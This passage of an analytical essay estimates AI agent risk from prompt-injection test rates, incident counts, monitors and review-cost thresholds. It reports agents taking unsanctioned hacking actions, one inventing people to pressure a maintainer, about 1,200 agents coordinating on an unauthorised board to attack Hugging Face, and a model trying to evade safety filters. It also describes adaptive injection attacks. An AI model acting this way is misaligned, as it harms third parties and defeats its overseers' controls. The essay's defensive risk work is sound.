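| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates every result, probably because some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attempt has a 7.8% chance of success in 60% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 33% within ten attempts and 60% within 100, close to the results for Opus 4.5. More attempts soon stop helping because only the hard scenarios are left. An agent's owner would therefore want to know which kind of scenario the agent is in, which the average doesn't show.

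An expected-loss calculation has to multiply the one-attempt rate by the number of injected emails, or the 15-attempt rate by the number of attackers who each send 15. Multiplying the 15-attempt rate by the number of emails would overstate Opus 5's risk tenfold.

The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6, which gave way so often in a graphical interface, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that attacks on agents browsing the web without safeguards succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 29.7% against Mythos 5, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, but more did when they arrived through tools and outside content.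 Email is outside content, so an email agent's owner needs the success rate for that kind of attack.

A test with a fixed list of attacks also becomes easier to pass as developers train against it. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing what fails. Anthropic's browser tests used a program that tries and combines techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment in 7.03% of single attempts, and in 2.09% with safeguards on.

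People can be adaptive attackers too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants were still finding attacks that worked when the competition ended.

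Participants could read the conversation before writing their injection and knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to an injection in a single turn, rather than as a real-world attack frequency. The bound holds only for attackers no better than the participants. The organisers plan to repeat the competition with new scenarios because fixed tests go out of date quickly.

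### The rule of three

Browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios with Anthropic's protections turned on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. How low does this result show the true success rate to be?

If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* × *p* = 3. This gives the rule of three:

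95% upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*.

For 129 scenarios the bound is 2.3%. An agent that failed in 2% of scenarios like these would have a 7% chance of the same perfect result. (A Bayesian with a uniform prior would get almost the same bound.)

| Claim about the example agent | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| It complies with less than 2% of injections | 150 injections |
| A new filter has cut this to less than 0.02% | 15,000 injections |
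| It exports records for less than 0.000002 of emails | 1.5 million emails |

The agent reads 365,000 emails a year, so the last test would take about four years of ordinary operation. By then the company will have changed the agent's language model, tools or instructions, probably several times, and the early results will describe an earlier version of the agent. A new model can be safer or riskier than the one it replaces. Opus 5 resisted far more browser attacks than Opus 4.8, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

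Testing with injections alone needs 10,000 times fewer trials because it skips the clean emails. The team then has to estimate separately how many injections arrive, and the test injections have to resemble the real ones.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true compliance rate is 0.5%, a quarter of the 2% limit, it has only a 47% chance of resisting all 150 injections. One successful injection raises the bound to about 4.7 / *n*, so the team would need 237 attempts with only one success to support the same claim. The team should choose the number of attempts beforehand, because it no longer has a 95% bound if it keeps testing until the bound looks good or starts again after a bad result.

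### Ten runs out of 122

AISI also published a count of real failures in its *Incident Report* (August 2026). AISI had given seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with access to the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

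Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The usual margin of error works badly for small counts, and with no failures at all it shrinks to zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate *r* in *n* trials, its two ends are

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For AISI's count, the interval runs from 4.5% to 14.4%.

The average does not show how much the models differed. AISI traced 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine runs were of Mythos 5.

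| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The 8.2% therefore depends on the mix of models. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, it would have been two and a half times higher.

It also can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents misbehave. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access open, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The interval covers only random variation among similar runs, so it would be just as narrow if the test conditions were nothing like those in an office.

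Even for that purpose it is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that one run has no effect on another. But one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

### When the agents are copies

Agents affected one another on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

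Treating these agents as 1,200 independent trials gives a rate of 58%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 61%. That interval is too narrow because the agents were working on the same evaluation and reading one another's messages. If the first few had acted differently, hundreds of others might have too. The incident therefore provides only one observation for estimating how often a group of agents turns to attack.

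Statisticians allow for this by replacing the number of trials with an effective number:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two trials. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is about 10, and the interval widens to between 30% and 82%. Nobody has measured the correlation for these agents. The value of 0.1 just shows how quickly a small one uses up a large sample.

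Copies can also fail together without communicating. They share a language model, so a phrasing that works on one will often work on the rest. Trying one injection on 150 copies of the example agent is therefore much closer to one trial than to the 150 independent trials that the rule of three requires. For the same reason, a company that uses a second copy to check the first copy's emails can't multiply their miss rates to get the chance that both miss.

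### Incident records and operating logs

Records of past incidents come from real attacks, unlike test results, but they seldom show how many systems or attempts produced them. CORTEX's ranking of incident counts has this weakness, and so do the much better records of software flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that the number of reported vulnerabilities has risen sharply, partly because people now examine software they used to ignore, while the number with confirmed or probable exploitation has stayed largely flat. Using the number of reports to measure danger would therefore have suggested a sharp increase that didn't happen.

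An agent's own logs contain the missing denominator. Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 5 and found that the model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses). If a task takes 100 completions and the attempts are independent, a rate of 0.01% per completion means about a 1% chance of at least one attempt per task. The true figure could be higher, since monitoring can miss attempts.

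The example agent's logs would contain only about three injections in a month and about 36 in a year. A count of 36 has a relative spread of 17%, which is enough to estimate how often injections arrive. Someone still has to find them among the year's 365,000 emails, and the count will leave out any that are disguised well enough to escape notice, which are the ones most likely to work.

### Checking whether the probabilities are right

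Once a model produces probabilities, its owner can compare them with what happens. Suppose a monitor scores 100 runs of an agent, giving 80 of them a 10% risk of failure and the other 20 a 60% risk.

| Forecast | Runs | Failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| 60% | 20 | 6 | 30% |

A reliability diagram plots each forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the first point is on the diagonal, but the second is well below it, so the monitor overestimates the higher risk. With 20 runs, the observed rate of 30% is uncertain, but its 95% interval, from 15% to 52%, still excludes the forecast of 60%.

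The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)² over all the forecasts, where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. A failure after a 60% forecast adds 0.4² = 0.16, and a success adds 0.6² = 0.36. The monitor scores 0.132 over the 100 runs.

Forecasting 14%, the overall failure rate, for every run would score 0.120, which is better than the monitor's score. The monitor is still informative, because the runs it rated riskier failed three times as often. Relabelling its 60% forecasts as 30% improves its score to 0.114, which beats the constant forecast. The monitors in the last section can rank runs, but their developers have not yet published this kind of check.

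The Brier score is almost useless for very rare harms. A correct forecast of 0.000002 for each of the example agent's emails would score only 0.000000000004 better on average than a forecast of zero, even though it implies a loss of $292,000 a year rather than none. It is better to check the parts separately, by comparing the forecast number of injections with the logs and the forecast compliance rate with tests.

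### EPSS, a score built on exploitation data

Software security has a scoring system that learns from data on this scale. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known software vulnerability somewhere in the next 30 days. FIRST, the body behind CVSS, publishes new scores every day. The model learns from records of actual exploitation, using features such as the vulnerability's age and vendor, published attack code and online mentions.

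Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares EPSS with the common rule of fixing every vulnerability that CVSS scores at 7 or above. That rule covers about three quarters of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit in the following month, but a company has to fix 50.7% of all vulnerabilities, and only 6% of those are exploited. With EPSS, a company gets similar coverage by fixing 6% of vulnerabilities, 47% of which are exploited. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the current version, released on 15 June 2026, scored 0.633 against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

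Those figures come from the developer. An independent test of version 4 produced much less favorable results. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, looked at vulnerabilities 30 days after publication and had each system select 5% of them. They counted how many of those the US government added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities within 180 days.

| Published | Later listed | EPSS caught | CVSS caught | CVSS range, depending on ties |
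|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3 to 9 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 5 |

Random picks would have caught about two of the 40. EPSS clearly did better in 2025, although both systems missed 21 of the 40. The 2026 sample is too small to support a conclusion. The range for CVSS is wide because so many vulnerabilities scored exactly 9.8, and in 2025 the tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of its 1,919 places.

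The results look worse than the developer's largely because the task was harder. Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded vulnerabilities already on the government list, and only about one in 1,000 of the rest were added later. The developer scored old and new vulnerabilities together and counted any detected exploitation, which is far more common than being added to the list. The list is also incomplete, so some apparent false alarms may have been real attacks.

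Koscinski and colleagues criticise EPSS because fewer than 20% of the exploited vulnerabilities they studied had scored above 50% before they joined the list. This shows that EPSS seldom gives a confident warning, but its probabilities may still be right. A perfectly calibrated system can give 3% to a vulnerability that attackers go on to exploit, as long as they exploit about 3% of all vulnerabilities with that score. Empirical Security says that it improved calibration in version 5, but the figure that rose from 0.514 to 0.633 measures ranking, not calibration.

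EPSS can't score the example agent's risk of prompt injection. It covers catalogued flaws in software that many organisations run, while a support agent with its own instructions and tools exists in one company. EPSS's developers see about 12,000 of these catalogued flaws exploited every month. EPSS could help with the agent's published components, such as a plugin with a known flaw, but it gives the chance that the flaw is exploited anywhere, rather than at the company using the agent. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that fewer than 5% of exploited vulnerabilities reach more than 10% of organisations. If a flaw has an EPSS score of 50% and attacks on it would reach one organisation in 100, the average organisation's chance of being attacked is 0.5%.

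### RiskRubric, a score built on attack tests

The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body behind MAESTRO, bases its score for AI systems on attack tests. Its *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (June 2026) calculates residual risk from impact, likelihood and attack success rates, and produces a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. It covers language models, agents and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common protocol.

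*RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes the second version, which has six components: security, weighted at 20%, and transparency, reliability, privacy, safety and excessive agency, weighted at 16% each. Excessive agency replaces the vendor's reputation and covers whether a system stays within its authorised scope. Several organisations will run the tests, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. They must keep the raw results for audit and get stable scores when they retest the same system.

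This improves on rating likelihood by feel, because a better filter should change the test results and therefore the score, although the weights limit how much the score can change. In a plain weighted average, an agent that fails every security test but is otherwise perfect would score 80. The exact figure may differ because RiskRubric adjusts its weights to the type of system, but a buyer should look at the security component as well as the grade.

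The tests also can't show how many attacks an agent will face, so its owner still has to estimate that separately.

RiskRubric gives each score a confidence index based on how many different testing organisations contributed. Independent testers are useful because one may try an attack that another overlooked, but the index doesn't count attempts. If three testers each try ten injections and all of them fail, the combined results can rule out a compliance rate above about 10%. If a single tester tries 1,000 and all of them fail, the results can rule out a rate above 0.3%, but the score would get a lower confidence index.

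## What does each method cost to run, and which decision can it support?

Scoring ten threats with Zambare and colleagues' formula takes 30 ratings, which a small group could agree on in an afternoon. The other two methods need more resources, mostly people's time. The table's rows on skills and ease of audit are judgements, as are its entries on computing needs for the first two methods.

| | Product score | Bayesian estimate with simulation | Markov model learned online |
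|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Three ratings per threat | Attack tests, a count of real attacks, a range for the loss | A list of states, logged runs, a definition of failure |
| Staff skills | Knowledge of the agent | Red-teaming and statistics | Software engineering and model checking |
| Computation | By hand | A spreadsheet or short simulation | In *ProbGuard*, 430 ms per decision, or 5 to 28 ms with stored answers for up to 16 states |
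| Instrumentation | None | A test environment and email logs | A logging call at every tool use |
| When the result changes | When someone rates the threat again | After each round of tests | During a run |
| Ease of audit | Easy to follow, but hard to dispute without written reasons | Anyone with the prior and the counts can repeat it | An auditor needs the states, the counts and the software version |
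| Typical failure | Ties, and an order that depends on the labels | Test attacks that differ from real ones | States that leave out relevant history |

The Bayesian estimate for the example agent needs 50 test injections, a count of real injections and a figure for the loss. It takes much more work when experts have to supply the numbers. For example, Murray and colleagues' ransomware model required 100 estimates from each expert.

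Only the Markov monitor requires changes to the agent's software. Koohestani's AgentGuard needs one logging call added to each tool use and a configuration file with the states, actions and properties to check. A background thread periodically updates the model and runs the model checker, so the agent doesn't have to wait, but it may complete a dangerous action before the new figure is ready.

ProbGuard reports that computing the risk took almost all of the 430 milliseconds, while reading the agent's state took less than one. Its developers could compute the risks in advance and store them because their model stays fixed after deployment. A model that learns online keeps changing, so its operator must either repeat the full calculation or use a slightly outdated figure. Repeating it would be practical for the example agent, since at three decisions per email it would add just over 20 minutes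 of computing a day.

Defining the states and connecting them to the agent took about 200 lines of Python for ProbGuard's household robot and 250 for its simulated car. Four yes-or-no facts give up to 16 states, and each additional fact doubles that maximum.

### What each output can decide

| Output for the example agent | Decision it can support | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Product score: 9 out of 27 | Which threats to examine first | Whether to deploy, because 9 isn't an amount of loss, or when to stop a run, because the score stays at 9 |
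| Bayesian estimate: $281,000 a year, with a 95th percentile of $833,000 | Whether to deploy, and which fix saves the most | Which email to stop, because the estimate covers a whole year |
| Markov model: a chance of export that rises from 0.000002 to 0.02 to 0.1 within a run | Whether to stop the next action | Whether to deploy, unless someone adds the number of emails and the size of the loss |

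If tests show that a filter halves the compliance rate, it would save about $140,000 a year, which the company can compare with the filter's price.

The $833,000 figure means that, given the test results and the prior, there is a 5% chance that the *average* yearly loss is higher than that. It is not an estimate of the loss in a single bad year, which could be higher.

With the imperfect detector described earlier, an alarm raises the chance of an export only to about 0.00018, not 0.02. Whether that justifies acting depends on the action's downsides.

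### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a person can check an email for $5 before the agent acts on it, and the check always prevents the $400,000 loss. If the chance of an export is *p*, skipping the check costs *p* × $400,000 on average. Review therefore pays when

*p* > $5 / $400,000 = 0.0000125.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model and cites work on it from 1977 onwards. The model again multiplies probability by impact, but both are now estimated quantities, so the company can compare the result with the price of a review.

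The average email's expected loss is only $0.80, so reviewing every email would cost more than it saves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same result for an agent whose actions all carry equal risk. The cheapest policy is to review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. Reviewing only some actions can be cheapest when unreviewed mistakes lead to more mistakes. In one such example, the harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

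A detector gives the company a better option because it separates the emails by risk. A flagged email has an expected loss of about $71, well above the $5 cost of a review.

| Emails reviewed | Reviews a year | Cost of reviews | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $292,000 | $292,000 |
| Flagged | 3,680 | $18,400 | $29,200 | $47,600 |
| All | 365,000 | $1,825,000 | $0 | $1,825,000 |

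Real reviewers make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the probability *r* that an error remains after review, so that review pays when

*p* > *r* + (review cost / loss).

If a reviewer misses one export in five, *r* is 0.2 × *p* and the threshold rises only to 0.0000156. Mistakes that reviewers introduce matter more. If one review in 1,000 caused an equally expensive mistake, *r* would be at least 0.001, and reviewing a flagged email would do more harm than good.

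The $5 review cost is also a simplification, because a reviewer's time costs more when other work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this congestion cost, which raises the threshold for review as reviewers get busier. For the example agent, reviewing a flagged email is worthwhile only if the review costs no more than $71. If there is only time for a fixed number of reviews, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) recommends choosing the cases with the largest expected saving, which aren't always the most likely errors. A 5% chance of wrongly refunding $100 has an expected loss of $5, so it should be reviewed after a flagged email with a 0.018% chance of an export.

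Too many reviews can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 cases and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people, so the percentages don't apply to real reviewers. The example agent's ten alerts a day would stay below the 25 cases that the simulated reviewer handles perfectly.

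### Letting the agent decide when to ask

A company could skip the monitor and have the agent ask for help when it is unsure. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested this with eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

The cost-loss rule also gives the best threshold here, which is to escalate when the model's chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error). In practice, the accuracy at which models escalated half their cases ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some would usually escalate even if they were always right. Model size didn't predict this threshold, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

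The models also misjudged their own accuracy, and were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The example agent should escalate when the chance that an email is safe is below 99.99875%, and for a flagged email that chance is about 99.982%. If the agent overestimated it by 0.017 percentage points, it would let the flagged email through. One model in the study overestimated its accuracy by as much as 41 percentage points. The study's tasks had nothing to do with security, but an error a thousandth of that size would be too large for this decision.

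Telling a model the costs helped only in some cases. When Qwen3.5-9B was told that an error cost four times as much as escalating, its share of correct choices rose from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. Training the model to work through the cost calculation brought this to almost 100%, but only when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary code can compare a probability with a threshold, so it seems better to do that step in code and focus on estimating the probability.

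### AURA

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a simpler monitor that needs no attack tests or Markov model. A language model rates each proposed action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility. The software then takes a weighted average:

score = 100 × Σ(weight × rating) / Σ(weights).

If a dimension applies in several contexts, such as an untrusted website or an unverified user, its rating is itself a weighted average across them. In the sample settings, the agent proceeds if the score is below 30, applies a safeguard if it is from 30 to 60, and asks a person if it is above 60. In the paper's only worked example, an agent is about to submit personal data to create an account on an untrusted website. The action scores 58, so the agent confirms which email address to use and verifies the user's identity before submitting the form.

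An average score can be low even when one risk is serious. Suppose the example agent is about to email one customer's records to another, and the language model rates the action 1.0 for privacy but 0.1 on four other dimensions. With equal weights, the score is 28 and the agent sends the email. AURA also calculates how concentrated the risk is, which here would be 72 out of 100. The paper recommends a targeted review in such cases, but the sample settings use only the score.

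The threshold of 60 is also not based on costs. Two actions with the same score get the same treatment, even if a mistake would cost $50 in one case and $400,000 in the other. An operator could set different thresholds for different actions, but would need estimates of probability and loss to choose them well.

AURA stores past scores and decisions, and reuses them for similar actions. This saves calls to the language model, which could matter a lot because the reasoning monitors in DreamGuard's tests were slow. The memory also includes approvals, so if a user consistently approves sign-ups, the agent can start making low-risk ones without asking. A tired reviewer who approves everything would therefore cause the agent to ask less often.

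Satta Chiris and Mishra list reduced data leakage among AURA's "observed" benefits, but they report no user study, error rates or timings. Turan tested similar scoring by having a language model rate the risk of 125 coding-agent actions from 0 to 100, with simple rules handling the clear cases. Most of the actions were deliberately difficult. To catch every dangerous action, the system had to stop nearly all the safe ones too. Three reviewers simulated by language models agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, with an agreement coefficient of 0.52.

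*AURA-Eval* (2026), a separate framework despite its name, had language models judge whether agents' actions were safe. The models agreed with people in 66 of 84 cases (79%), while people agreed with one another 89% of the time. This level of agreement may be enough to compare agents on a benchmark, but it's a weak basis for approving individual actions when one mistake could do serious damage.

### TrustX ARC

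*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts agents into three tiers before deployment. A rater scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and the ways data can leave. A 3 on any dimension, or full autonomy, puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest. Tier 3 controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval.

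Under Liu and colleagues' rules, also averaging the ratings can't help to separate the lower two tiers, although they say it does. An agent with any rating of 2 is already in at least Tier 2, and an agent with only 1s has an average of 1, below the 1.5 that would move it up. The highest rating therefore decides the tier, apart from the separate question about autonomy.

This avoids the main problem with multiplying ratings, because changing the labels from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 50 wouldn't move any agent to a different tier. But the tiers don't help much in deciding which agent or fix matters most. The example agent would get a 3 on four dimensions: nobody approves its replies, it handles customer records, it can send data outside the company, and a leak can't be undone. Having a person approve every reply would remove only one of those 3s, and a filter that stops 99% of injections would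 remove none, so the agent would stay in Tier 3 either way.

None of the twelve dimensions covers whether an agent reads untrusted material, which is how prompt injections arrive. *Agent Risk Assessment*, a rating from the security vendor Lakera, does. Following Simon Willison's rule of thumb, it rates an agent as critical if the agent has access to confidential data, exposure to untrusted content and a path to an untrusted destination. The software works from the agent's configuration, so it can rate many agents without a meeting, but Lakera notes that it doesn't cover live behaviour.

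The ARC paper applies the tiers to seven typical agents, placing four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Some of the ratings are hard to reconcile with the rubric. The transaction agent gets a 1 for action authority, which means "read-only or advisory", although the paper defines such agents by their ability to execute payments. A score of 3 would move it to the top tier. A coding assistant that only suggests code is rated Tier 2, although another table in the paper puts it in Tier 1.

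Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that a tier describes an agent at one point in time, though the agent may change. They report no study of whether different raters agree or whether agents in higher tiers cause more harm. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of agents, proposes a study of both questions for its own ratings, with at least two independent experts per agent, but nobody has carried it out yet.

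### Using the methods together

Mo and colleagues present ranking and mathematical models as alternative ways to choose a response to a risk. A company could also use both, starting with a ranking to decide which agents need a mathematical model.

Coarse ratings are good enough for this triage, and they give people something to discuss. For each agent that needs more work, triage should produce a grade and a specific harm to test for. For the example agent, that harm is an export of customer records caused by an injected email.

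The red team then tests for that harm, and an analyst combines the results with the number of attacks and the size of the loss into an estimate that informs the decision to deploy. The estimate also gives the monitor's developers the loss they need to set the review threshold. The tests show which steps lead up to an export and should become states. If 10 of the 50 test injections led to a query and none to an export, those counts can be the monitor's starting point for injected emails. The developers must keep them separate from the counts for ordinary email, because every email in the test was an attack.

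Once the agent is running, the company should use its logs to update the yearly estimate. If the logs show 73 injections in a year instead of 36.5, the expected loss doubles to about $562,000, and the company should reconsider the deployment. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) warns that an agent can deteriorate without any user editing it, because the models, tools and permissions it depends on have changed. The company therefore has to monitor those as well as the agent's instructions, and test again when they change.

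If the monitor combines several detectors, the upper bounds that Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate can rule out some reviews without assuming independence. A review isn't worth its cost when the upper bound on an export's probability is below 0.0000125. A bound above that threshold doesn't show whether a review is worthwhile.

Published systems cover parts of this process. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* combines simulation before release with monitoring afterwards. The monitor reads a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions, which auditors could also use. But *Beyond Component Testing* finds that most monitoring papers describe local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulation and audit records, so a company would have to build most of those connections itself.

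Combining the methods also adds work and can make weak numbers look well supported. The same $400,000 estimate goes into both the yearly loss and the review threshold, so an error in it makes both wrong. If a monitor reports a risk of 0.000178, that figure is more precise than 50 tests can support.

Deciding which emails to review requires much less precision than that. Reviewing a flagged email is worth the cost unless the company has overestimated its $71 expected loss by a factor of 14. An unflagged email has an expected loss of about $0.08, so it isn't worth reviewing unless the true figure is 60 times higher. Even if attackers learned to evade the detector 90% of the time, a flagged email would still have an expected loss of about $8. The detector would then prevent far less harm, but the rule for when to review would stay the same.

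Doing the extra work for every agent is harder to justify. Triage saves effort only if some agents can stop there, and ARC put none of its seven examples in the lowest tier. A better test is whether more evidence could change a decision. If the example agent saves the company $2 million a year, deployment is worthwhile at an expected loss of either $281,000 or $833,000, provided that the company could survive a bad year. If the agent saves $500,000, deployment is worthwhile only at the lower figure, so another round of tests could be worth paying for. The company can stop after triage if an agent's worst plausible loss is less than the cost of the tests.
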